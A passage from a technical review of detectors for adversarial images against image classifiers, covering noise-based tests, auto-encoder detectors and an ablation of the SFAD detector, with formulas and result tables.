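For the test-time probe, let the margin $m$ be the lead of the top class over its nearest rival, measured in logits. If the noise shifts that lead by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, following a bell curve, the prediction flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

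| Margin | Flips at σ = 0.1 | Flips at σ = 1 | Flips at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (attack that barely succeeds) | 0.1% | 38% | 49% |
| 2 (ordinary benign input) | almost never | 2.3% | 42% |
| 5 (high-confidence attack) | almost never | 0.00003% | 31% |

At $\sigma = 1$ the probe separates a weak attack from a benign input quite well. A detector that makes ten noisy copies of each input, and flags the input when at least two copies change class, flags 94% of weak attacks with a margin of 0.3 and 2% of benign inputs with a margin of 2. It would flag none of these inputs with much less noise and nearly all of them with much more.

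The probe fails in the bottom row. An attack that reaches a margin of 5 looks more stable than the benign input, so a detector that counts flips rates the benign input as more suspicious. The high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to reach such a margin, and PGD can reach one too.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used DeepFool to measure how far CIFAR-10 images lay from the nearest boundary between classes. The average distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for the originals. The adversarial images were slightly farther from a boundary, so closeness to a boundary cannot explain why they are detectable.

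### Comparing log-odds with and without noise

Roth and colleagues measure the average direction in which noise moves the logits, rather than how often it flips the prediction. Suppose an adversarial input has a margin of 5, and noise lowers that margin by 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The prediction flips only about twice in 10,000 tries. But if noise lowers the margin of a typical benign input by only 0.2 on average, the two inputs are easy to tell apart by averaging over many noisy copies. With 256 copies, the standard error of the average shift is $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06, while the average shifts of the two inputs differ by 1.3.

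Let $y$ be the predicted class, $z$ any other class, and $f_y$ and $f_z$ their logits. The log-odds are $f_z(x) - f_y(x)$, which is negative as long as $y$ is ahead. Adding noise $\eta$ changes them by

$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big] .$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test compares each change with what is normal for the pair. On clean training images of class $y$, it records the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ of the change. The score and the rule for flagging are

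$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta[g_{y,z}(x,\eta)] - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}, \qquad \text{flag if } \max_{z \ne y} \big( \bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z} \big) \ge 0 .$$

For example, if a model gives an image logits of 10 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", the log-odds of cat against dog are −4. Under noise the average logits are 8.5 and 7, and the log-odds rise to −1.5, a change of 2.5. If the change for real images of dogs has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, the score is 4.4, and a threshold of 3 would flag the image. The test also suggests that the image was originally a cat.

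Roth and colleagues think this works because an attack fits its alteration so closely to one image that adding noise weakens its effect. An adversarial image was also about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the data. When they moved away from adversarial images in random directions, the probability of the original class rose, a pattern they call an adversarial cone. The original class generally did not become the most probable one, so adding noise and using the new prediction would not correct the error.

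The full test draws uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, with 256 copies for each combination, and takes a majority vote. It is therefore expensive, although a single well-chosen kind of noise did nearly as well. Against PGD and a zero-knowledge attacker, the results were:

| Target model | Dataset | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 99.1% |
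| 7-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| 4-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.3% | 99.9% |

For the 7-layer network, the test also caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner inputs at a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack. Computing its scores requires no examples of attacks, but they chose the thresholds for the published results on a held-out set that included adversarial images.

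### What later tests found

The test did much worse on other attacks when Wójcik and colleagues used it as a rival to their own detector in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*. The AUROC figures for the log-odds test, in per cent, include these:

| Attack | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2 | 46.3 | 38.3 | 65.1 |
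| BIM | 69.0 | 59.9 | 43.5 | 70.3 |
| DeepFool | 58.3 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 77.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.3 | 57.6 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| PGD | 97.9 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 99.1 |

The test remained excellent against PGD, where it beat the layer-wise auto-encoders without attack data on every dataset and model. It was mediocre on most other attacks and often worse than guessing on FGSM. This may be because FGSM takes a single large step and does not refine the alteration to suit the image, so the alteration survives noise better.

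The gap between BIM and PGD is odd, because the two attacks are nearly the same. A difference in the size of the alterations may explain part of it, since Roth and colleagues found that detection improved with larger alterations. The number of steps is an unlikely explanation, because they found that detection hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 steps of PGD.

The Carlini-Wagner results are harder to reconcile. Wójcik and colleagues write that the original study had not tested the attacks on which the method failed, but it had tested Carlini-Wagner. A detector that catches 91.6% of attacks at a 4.8% false-positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 87%, because its detection rate cannot fall as the threshold is relaxed. The later AUROCs of 45% to 72% are far below that. The two studies used different target models and attack settings, and the later one counted noisy images as benign. Any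 of these differences could contribute to the gap, but neither study isolates their effects.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that the log-odds test rests on a common misconception, that quirks of the inputs produced by standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial inputs. The uneven results above support this objection, even though they come from attacks that did not take the detector into account.

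### Noise inside the model

A detector can also disturb the model and leave the input alone. Wang, Liu and Chang (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, add noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measure the label-change rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. If $W_l$ are the weights of layer $l$ and $\xi$ is the noise, the rate over $N$ images is

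$$r_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[ f(x_i;\, W_l + \xi) \neq f(x_i;\, W_l) \big] .$$

They compute it for natural and adversarial images at several noise levels, then select a few dominant layers to disturb. For example, if noise in one layer changed the label of 5% of natural images and 8% of adversarial ones, while noise in another changed 5% and 60%, only the second layer would be worth disturbing. The detector then uses the selected layers to separate the two groups progressively.

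Wang and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers with weights cut to 8 bits, as a chip in a small device might store them. They used a universal perturbation, which they regard as the most practical attack on such chips. The best result was 88% detection at a false-positive rate of about 5%, for MobileNet, a network designed for phones. Selecting the layers requires adversarial images, so a different attack might call for different layers. A universal perturbation is also an unusual test case, since the same pattern has to work on many images instead of being tailored to each one.

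The layers that react most strongly to an attack are not necessarily the best ones for detecting it. *NoiseCAM* (2023) compared adversarial images with images containing statistically similar Gaussian noise, and found that the deeper layers of VGG-16 were more sensitive to both. It also found that detection thresholds based on how far vulnerable layers deviated on non-adversarial images were unreliable. Its preferred method uses class activation maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the prediction.

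In *HASI*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) addressed high-confidence attacks. They ran each image through the model with and without internal noise, and added up the absolute differences between the resulting class probabilities. With two classes, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15) gives a sum of 0.1, and a reversal to (0.1, 0.9) gives 1.6. At a noise level of 10%, the distributions of this sum were almost identical for benign and adversarial images. At 90%, both distributions shifted to higher values but still overlapped heavily, much as one would expect from the margin table.

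HASI creates noise by ignoring some of the model's weights, and it ignores a larger share of them when the original prediction is more confident. It classifies the image as benign if the original and noisy runs differ very little, and as adversarial if they differ a great deal. If the difference falls in between, HASI runs the model again with fresh noise and averages the results.

The margin formula explains part of the benefit. If $\sigma$ is proportional to $m$, the flip probability is the same for every input. For example, it is 2.3% both for a margin of 2 with $\sigma = 1$ and for a margin of 5 with $\sigma = 2.5$. Scaling the noise therefore cancels the advantage of a high-confidence attack, but it separates adversarial inputs from benign ones only if adversarial inputs flip more often under noise of the same relative size. Samavatian and colleagues follow earlier work in supposing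 that they do, because adversarial inputs occupy small pockets of the input space and a disturbance easily moves them out.

On ImageNet, HASI detected on average 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet-50, at a false-positive rate of 6%. The table compares HASI on VGG16 with feature squeezing, which checks whether the prediction changes when the image is simplified, at the same false-positive rate. The attacks targeted the next most likely class. The confidence setting is the target margin by which the wrong class should outscore the others.

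| Attack | Confidence setting | HASI | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 10 | 91% | 84% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 70 | 84% | 6% |
| EAD, $L_1$ | 10 | 91% | 78% |
| EAD, $L_1$ | 70 | 78% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 5 | 67% | 100% |

Feature squeezing collapsed at the high setting, while HASI lost only 7 to 13 points. HASI did worse on the $L_0$ attack, which changes few pixels but by large amounts. Simplifying an image may well remove such isolated changes more reliably than noise in the weights counters them.

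### A dual auto-encoder with noisy codes

The detector of Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks with Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, uses noise only during training. It takes the image itself as input, not the target model's hidden-layer outputs. An encoder $E$ compresses the image to a code of 64 numbers, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds it twice, once from the code and once from a copy with Gaussian noise $\xi$ added. Training minimises

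$$\| x - D(E(x)) \|^2 + \| D(E(x)) - D(E(x) + \xi) \|^2$$

together with several other terms. The right-hand part requires the code and its noisy version to produce the same image. The intention is that a small change to the image, such as an attack, should also leave its code nearly unchanged.

The formula does not guarantee that similar images get nearby codes, although Gao and colleagues say that the training does. The noise is added to the code, so the loss makes the decoder tolerate small changes in its input but does not directly stop the encoder from sending two similar images to distant codes. The encoder could even make every code a hundred times larger, so that the noise hardly mattered. Another training term discourages this scaling by pushing the codes towards a fixed distribution, with a separate network measuring how well they match it.

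The remaining terms increase the mutual information between the image and its code. A network $T$ receives pairs, each made of a code and a set of image features from the encoder, and estimates the probability that the two belong to the same image. Training of both $T$ and the encoder maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log T\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[\log (1 - T)\big] .$$

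If the codes contain no information about the images, $T$ can do no better than output 0.5 every time, which gives the term a value of −1.39. If every code identifies its image, the value approaches 0. One version of the term uses features of the whole image, and another averages over locations within it. The variational information bottleneck penalises the same mutual information that this method rewards. Gao and colleagues want the codes of different images to be far apart, so that the codes of an image and its altered copy are close by comparison.

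After training, the decoder is no longer needed. A small network learns to classify images from their codes, and the detector flags an image when this network and the target model assign it different classes. Training the detector requires no adversarial examples, and one copy can protect several target models that use the same classes.

The drawback is that any honest disagreement is a false alarm. The tests counted clean and slightly noisy images as benign, and used only images that the target model had classified correctly:

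| Dataset | Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 93.6% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.4% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 90.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | PGD | 93.0% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Carlini-Wagner | 93.4% | 31.8% |

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the detection rate for PGD on VGG16 rose to 98.9%, because two classifiers rarely choose the same wrong class when there are so many. The reported accuracy of 80.5% on equal numbers of benign and adversarial images implies a false-positive rate of about 38%.

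Gao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the small network, which is 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the target model. The false-positive rate can exceed that gap because the two classifiers make errors on different images. Every image that only the small network gets wrong raises a false alarm, and the target model's own errors on other images don't reduce that count.

On MNIST under FGSM, adding the mutual-information and distribution terms to a plain dual auto-encoder raised the detection rate from 81.4% to 88.8% and cut the false-positive rate from 14.4% to 1.5%. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the false-positive rate fell by only one percentage point. None of the comparisons removed the noisy codes, so the study does not measure the noise's contribution. It also does not give separate false-positive rates for clean and noisy images.

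### Telling ordinary noise from an attack

Cameras and radio links add noise that no attacker put there, and a detector that reacts to any disturbance will flag it. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, tried to avoid this by using the predicted class. Their conditional variational auto-encoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each class. If the target model assigns an image $x$ to class $y$, the score is

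$$\| x - D_y(E_y(x)) \|^2 .$$

If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog, the detector reconstructs the image with an auto-encoder trained only on dogs, and the error is large. Random noise of the same maximum size as the attacker's change seldom alters the prediction, so the detector usually uses the cat auto-encoder, which reconstructs the noisy image fairly well. On CIFAR-10, the noise raised the target model's error rate only from 8.9% to 9.4%.

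The detector ranks each image's score against those of clean training images and flags the images that rank highest. The AUROC figures below are percentages. A good result for random noise is 50, which means that noisy images score like clean ones. Kalaria and colleagues also ran MagNet's detector and PuVAE, a variational auto-encoder meant for cleaning images, and used PuVAE's reconstruction error as its score.

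| Input | Conditional, MNIST | MagNet, MNIST | PuVAE, MNIST | Conditional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52 | 61 | 72 | 51 |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 99 | 98 | 96 | 91 |
| FGSM, $L_2$ | 95 | 84 | 60 | 63 |
| PGD | 97 | 98 | 95 | 78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99 | 98 | 92 | 86 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 86 | 86 | 75 |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean digits would flag about 6% of those with random noise for the conditional auto-encoder, 11% for MagNet and 21% for PuVAE. On MNIST, the conditional method tolerates noise with almost no loss in detection. On CIFAR-10 it is just as tolerant, but it detects PGD and DeepFool only moderately well.

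The detector picks an auto-encoder based on the predicted class, so if the target model misclassifies a benign image, the detector uses the wrong auto-encoder and will probably flag the image. An attack that fails to change the prediction will usually pass, as random noise does.

### Noise on the line between two computers

In the networks that Yousefi and Debroy split between a device and a server, the connection adds noise even if the original image was clean. They model it as bursts of interference. Each affected value receives a random number $N$ whose distribution they define through its characteristic function,

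$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{iuN}\big] = e^{-\kappa |u|^{\alpha}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale. With $\alpha = 2$ this is ordinary Gaussian noise. With a smaller $\alpha$ the variance is infinite, and very large values turn up now and then.

This noise caused many false alarms in the basic detector but barely affected the classifier. Even the "severe" setting lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. The classifier has learned to ignore much of the variation between images of the same class.

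To the reconstruction error and the shift in the code, their noise-aware detector adds the median of the absolute residuals $R_i$ and the median absolute deviation,

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i \big| R_i - \mathrm{median}(R) \big| .$$

An example with five values shows why medians help:

| Case | Absolute residuals | Squared error | Median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, clean | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
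| Benign, one burst | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 6.0 | 36.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Forged, all values off | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.90 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The burst looks far more suspicious than the forgery by squared error, while the median flags only the forgery. The MAD is the same in all three cases in this example, but it would rise if an attack made the residuals more uneven across most of the values.

Yousefi and Debroy say that the detector has prior knowledge of the noise. They use that knowledge mainly by choosing statistics that resist bursts and by training on benign outputs that may already be noisy. The score does not contain $\alpha$ or $\kappa$. The approach depends on bursts hitting a minority of values and forgeries changing most of them, so a forgery confined to a few values would look like interference.

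The table gives results for VGG19 cut at layer 20. The AUROC ranges cover five strengths of attack.

| Noise | α | Chance that a value is hit | Share of samples affected | Loss of classifier accuracy (points) | AUROC, noise-unaware | AUROC, noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.6 | 1% | 30% | 0.16 | 35–73% | 82–86% |
| Severe | 1.4 | 10% | 30% | 0.57 | 31–65% | 56–85% |
| Extreme | 1.2 | 15% | 50% | 8.29 | 43–64% | 47–69% |

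Several of the noise-unaware figures are below 50%. The added statistics corrected this under moderate noise and helped less as the noise grew.

The noise-aware detector had the higher AUROC in 36 of 39 comparisons across the study's networks, layers, noise levels and attack strengths. The gain varied widely. With severe noise, AUROC rose from 53% to 95% for AlexNet cut at layer 3, but stayed at 93% for MobileNet cut at layer 50 when the extra statistics were added. The noise in every test came from the same family of distributions that had guided the design, so the detector was not tested on interference that affects most of the values at once.

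## A detector that combines all three, and what each part adds

SFAD combines an auto-encoder, a bottleneck block and added noise in a single detector. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) revises the paper that had introduced SFAD three months earlier, keeping the design and most of the results. Both versions include an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much worse it performs. The ablation uses the same target models and attacks throughout, so it compares the three transformations more directly than separate studies can.

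### From three hidden layers to four classifiers

SFAD takes the outputs of the target model's last three layers. Each output $z_j$ goes into its own small network, a layer classifier, which learns from benign images to predict the class. A combining classifier then learns to predict the class from the three layer classifiers' predictions.

Aldahdooh and colleagues followed Sotgiu and colleagues in reading three layers, but they describe SFAD as a prototype and say the best set of layers has yet to be found. They also tried reading only one or two layers. On CIFAR-10, using more than one layer helped against every attack they tested. On MNIST, it helped mainly against PGD with large budgets and against two black-box attacks, one of which changes only a few pixels.

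Each layer classifier begins by processing $z_j$. If $z_j$ has $Z$ channels, the auto-encoder's convolutional layers reduce them to $Z/2$, $Z/4$ and $Z/16$, then restore them in the same steps. With 512 channels, the narrowest point has 32. The block then adds its input back to the result:

$$a(z_j) = z_j + D\big(E(z_j)\big) .$$

Another block enlarges and shrinks the feature maps. It doubles their width and height twice by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values as weighted averages of the nearest old ones. It then halves them twice by averaging neighbouring values, and adds its input back. Under the usual interpolation rule, enlarging and shrinking a single row of values in this way gives

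$$u_i = \tfrac{5}{32}\, z_{i-1} + \tfrac{22}{32}\, z_i + \tfrac{5}{32}\, z_{i+1} .$$

The block turns a row of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.16, 0.69, 0.16, 0, so it is a slight blur, and it has no weights to train. Aldahdooh and colleagues reason that a benign signal contains global information, and that enlarging and shrinking the signal measures how well that information can be rebuilt. The blur mixes only neighbouring positions, but the last feature maps of their CIFAR-10 classifier are so small that neighbours cover much of the image.

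A parallel branch injects Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 before and after the auto-encoder. The layer classifier places the noisy and clean channels side by side and passes them to the bottleneck block, which narrows them to 256 channels. A fully connected layer of 512 units follows, and then the classifier outputs the class probabilities.

With ten classes, the combining classifier receives 30 probabilities and passes them through a fully connected layer of 128 units. The idea is that an attack that fools one layer classifier may not fool the others, so an adversarial input should produce an unusual set of predictions.

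### Deep Neural Rejection, which leaves the outputs unprocessed

SFAD takes its overall layout from Deep Neural Rejection, the detector of Sotgiu and colleagues. That detector also attaches a classifier to each of the last three layers and combines their outputs in another classifier. It rejects an input if the highest combined class score is below a threshold. It feeds the hidden-layer outputs to its classifiers as they are, and the classifiers are support vector machines instead of neural networks. For class $c$, such a machine computes

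$$s_c(z) = b_c + \sum_i a_{c,i}\, e^{-\gamma \| z - z_i \|^2} ,$$

where the $z_i$ are selected training examples and $b_c$, $a_{c,i}$ and $\gamma$ are settings. Each exponential measures how close $z$ is to one example. With $\gamma = 1$, an example at distance 1 contributes 0.37 of its weight, and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. Far from all the examples the sum vanishes and every class score falls back to its offset $b_c$. If the offsets are low, the detector rejects anything unlike the benign data, whatever the attack.

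SFAD's neural networks are not guaranteed to become less confident as an input moves away from the training data. The logits of a network with ReLU units can keep growing with that distance, which may make the network more confident. SFAD therefore relies on its processing blocks and a separate score for abstaining to reduce confidence in unusual inputs.

Aldahdooh and colleagues argue that classifiers that take raw hidden-layer outputs as input share the target model's errors. If they are right, Deep Neural Rejection has a different weakness. Comparing it with SFAD cannot test this argument, because the two detectors differ in classifier type and abstention score as well as in processing. SFAD's ablation is a better test because one configuration removes all the processing blocks and keeps everything else.

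### Training a classifier to abstain

The abstention score comes from SelectiveNet, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv introduced in 2019. SelectiveNet is a method for selective prediction, in which a classifier can abstain instead of predicting a class. The network has one output that predicts the class and another that gives a selection score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The classifier abstains if $g(x)$ is below a threshold.

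Training has to stop the network from abstaining on everything. Let $\ell_i$ be the classification loss on example $i$ and $g_i$ its selection score. The average selection score over $k$ examples is the coverage $\hat\phi$, roughly the share of examples that the network agrees to classify. SelectiveNet minimises

$$\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \ell_i\, g_i}{\hat\phi} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; c - \hat\phi\big)^2, \qquad \hat\phi = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i g_i .$$

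The fraction, called the selective risk, is the average loss weighted by the selection scores. The other term penalises coverage below a target $c$. SFAD sets $\lambda$ to 32, and $c$ to 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for MNIST.

Suppose that nine of ten training images have a loss of 0.1 and one difficult image has a loss of 3. If the network gives the nine easy images a selection score of 1, the score of the difficult image changes the total as follows:

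| Score of the difficult image | Coverage | Selective risk | Total, c = 0.9 | Total, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

With a target of 0.9, the network does best by abstaining completely on the difficult image. With a target of 1, abstaining completely increases the total loss, but lowering the score to 0.6 still reduces it because the penalty for a small shortfall is tiny. This is why the MNIST detector can learn a useful selection score even though its target is to classify everything.

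An auxiliary output predicts the class of every training image, including those with a low selection score. SFAD gives this output's loss the same weight as the selective loss. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain on their project page that this keeps the shared features accurate for both prediction and selection. Without it, the network could fail to learn from the images on which it abstains.

All four classifiers train this way, and only on benign images. A low selection score therefore means an image resembles the benign ones that were hard to classify. Nothing in the training makes the score fall for an adversarial input that looks like an easily classified member of the wrong class.

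### Three tests and one invented input

SFAD flags an input if it fails any of three tests. Let $P_S$ be the class probabilities from the combining classifier and $f(x)$ the target model's prediction. Let $g_k$ be the selection score from classifier $k$, with $k$ running over all four. The rule is

$$\max_c P_S(c) < \tau_{\text{conf}} \quad \text{or} \quad g_k < \tau_k \text{ for some } k \quad \text{or} \quad \arg\max_c P_S(c) \neq f(x) .$$

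SFAD uses confidence, selection and mismatch tests. To set $\tau_{\text{conf}}$, it computes a confidence threshold for each of the four classifiers and takes the largest.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the target model classifies it as a dog, and the detector produces these numbers:

| Classifier | Cat | Dog | Other | Selection score | Selection threshold | Confidence threshold |
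|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Layer classifier, third-last layer | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Layer classifier, second-last layer | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Layer classifier, last layer | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Combining classifier | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The input passes the selection test because all four scores exceed their thresholds. It passes the mismatch test because the combining classifier also predicts "dog". It fails the confidence test because that classifier's probability for "dog", 0.71, is below 0.80, the largest of the four confidence thresholds, so SFAD flags it. If SFAD had used the combining classifier's own threshold of 0.70, the input would have passed all three tests. SFAD would also have missed the input if the attack had raised the probability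 to 0.90 without changing the selection scores.

The thresholds limit the combined false positive rate of the three tests to 10%. The mismatch test has no adjustable threshold and produces a false positive whenever the combining classifier and the target model disagree about a benign image. If they disagree on 4% of benign images, for example, the confidence and selection tests can flag only another 6%. A less accurate combining classifier therefore requires looser thresholds for those two tests, so they flag fewer images.

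The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each test detected. Budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13/255.

| Dataset and attack | Selection | Confidence | Mismatch | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 69.2 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 97.8 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 95.8 | 95.0 | 58.9 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.4 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 18.7 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 47.3 | 81.7 | 43.5 | 87.4 |
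| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 39.1 | 86.5 | 37.8 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.05 | 33.7 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.4 | 18.7 | 67.7 | 1.3 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 10.2 | 100.0 | 58.5 | 100.0 |

Combining the tests helped most against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. No single test caught more than 74% of these inputs, but together they caught 97.8%. If the tests missed inputs independently, their expected combined rate would be 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, the tests caught more of the same inputs, and the confidence test alone accounted for most of the detections.

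The mismatch test caught none of the successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, because the combining classifier predicted the same wrong class as the target model every time. Aldahdooh and colleagues introduced the processing blocks to prevent such shared errors, but the blocks did not do so against PGD. SFAD instead detected attacks when the combining classifier had lower confidence in the wrong class or when one of the selection scores was low.

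The selection score was also erratic on inputs far from the training data. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the selection test flagged 71% of all attacked images at a budget of 0.2 but only 10% at 0.4, even though the larger change is much more visible to a person. Most of the images at 0.4 had selection scores above the thresholds, which is not surprising because the score was trained only to rank benign images by difficulty.

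### Where the design departs from its rationale

SFAD never computes a reconstruction error, either in training or as a detection score, even though Aldahdooh and colleagues justify its auto-encoder by the usual argument that adversarial inputs have a higher reconstruction error. Its losses contain only classification and selection terms, so the auto-encoder is trained like any other part of a classifier, and nothing pushes its output $D(E(z_j))$ to resemble its input $z_j$.

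Adding the input back weakens the argument further. If the block had learned to rebuild benign outputs perfectly, as in the example where benign points lie on the line $y = x$, the benign point (1, 1) would leave the block as (2, 2). An attacker who moved it to (1.1, 0.9) would get (1.1, 0.9) + (1, 1) = (2.1, 1.9). The benign part doubles while the alteration stays the same size, so the alteration falls from 10% of each coordinate to 5%. A detector based on reconstruction error would subtract the reconstruction from the input, leaving only the alteration.

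In discussing the ablation, Aldahdooh and colleagues offer another explanation. An auto-encoder that cannot rebuild its input may produce unfamiliar features, and the rest of the layer classifier may then be less confident. This could happen without a reconstruction score, but the explanation still assumes that the block treats benign and adversarial outputs differently, which the training does not require.

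SFAD adds noise with the GaussianNoise layer of Keras, a software library for building neural networks. By default, this layer adds noise only during training and passes its input on unchanged at test time. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not mention overriding the default. If they kept it, SFAD involves no randomness when it scores an input, so unlike the log-odds test and HASI, it does not test how stable a prediction is. The noise can then help only by changing what the layer classifiers learn.

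That effect may be modest. In a linear model, the penalty from noise this small is $0.0025\,\| w \|^2$, which matters only if the weights are large or the remaining error is small. The effect in a deep network is harder to predict, because noise is added before and after an auto-encoder whose weights are also changing.

### Removing the blocks one at a time

The ablation involved training ten versions of the detector for each dataset. One had all four blocks, one had none, four had a single block each, and four had every block but one. All ten kept the selection scores and the combining classifier. The table gives total accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Total accuracy also counts as correct any attacked inputs that the target model still classifies correctly. "Resampling" is the block that enlarges and shrinks the maps.

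| Blocks | PGD, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.4 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.43 | 0.17 | 14.09 | 4.79 | 20.95 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.17 | 80.02 | 83.67 | 88.98 |
| Noise only | 0.43 | 0.17 | 79.55 | 84.84 | 89.05 |
| Resampling only | 0.42 | 0.16 | 80.01 | 82.70 | 88.33 |
| Bottleneck only | 1.08 | 22.75 | 79.68 | 89.11 | 89.46 |
| Auto-encoder only | 4.21 | 33.74 | 73.00 | 83.71 | 87.03 |
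| All but resampling | 48.34 | 65.40 | 75.70 | 87.96 | 88.14 |
| All but noise | 36.61 | 60.23 | 78.62 | 88.32 | 88.63 |
| All but bottleneck | 12.58 | 18.21 | 78.55 | 88.09 | 89.26 |
| All but auto-encoder | 7.80 | 23.90 | 75.81 | 87.64 | 87.70 |
| All four | 57.91 | 68.78 | 79.01 | 89.80 | 90.02 |

For PGD at a budget of 0.05, the detector with no blocks scored 0.42%, about the same as having no detector. It flagged almost none of the attacks, although its thresholds allowed it to flag a tenth of benign images. It therefore rated PGD inputs as more normal than many benign images. This supports the argument against using raw hidden-layer outputs, because classifiers that read those outputs made the same errors as the target model with high confidence.

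Flagging 10% of inputs at random would score about 10.4% here. Each block alone scored lower, and so did the three blocks without the auto-encoder. The version without the bottleneck was barely better. Only versions with both the auto-encoder and the bottleneck detected a substantial share of these attacks.

Most of the benefit depends on combinations of blocks, so there is no good way to say what percentage of the improvement is due to any one block, such as the auto-encoder. Going from no blocks to all four raised total accuracy by 57.5 percentage points. Removing the auto-encoder from the full detector lowered it by 50.1 points, the bottleneck by 45.3, the noise by 21.3 and the resampling by 9.6, which adds up to 126.3. The gains from adding each block on its own to the empty detector add up to only 4.5 points.

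The ranking changed at a larger budget of 0.4. Removing the bottleneck lowered the score by 50.6 points, and removing the auto-encoder lowered it by 44.9. The drop from removing the noise shrank to 8.6 points, and the drop from removing the resampling shrank to 3.4. The bottleneck and the auto-encoder also became useful on their own, scoring 23% and 34% respectively.

The blocks made little difference against the other attacks in the table, except for FGSM at 0.4, where the score rose from 84% with no blocks to 100% with all four. The bottleneck alone also reached 100% on that attack, and on DeepFool it came within a point of all four blocks. With no blocks, the detector scored a point higher than the full version on FGSM at 0.05 and a point lower on Carlini-Wagner. A defender concerned with these attacks could do without most of the processing.

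The main reason to use all the blocks is therefore to defend against PGD. This is a good reason, since PGD is a standard attack and an undefended classifier has almost no resistance to it. But it also means that the detector's main advantage depends on how one attack behaves against one small classifier.

### The weaker pattern on handwritten digits

On MNIST, the detector without any blocks was already excellent against weak attacks. These are some of the total accuracies, again in per cent:

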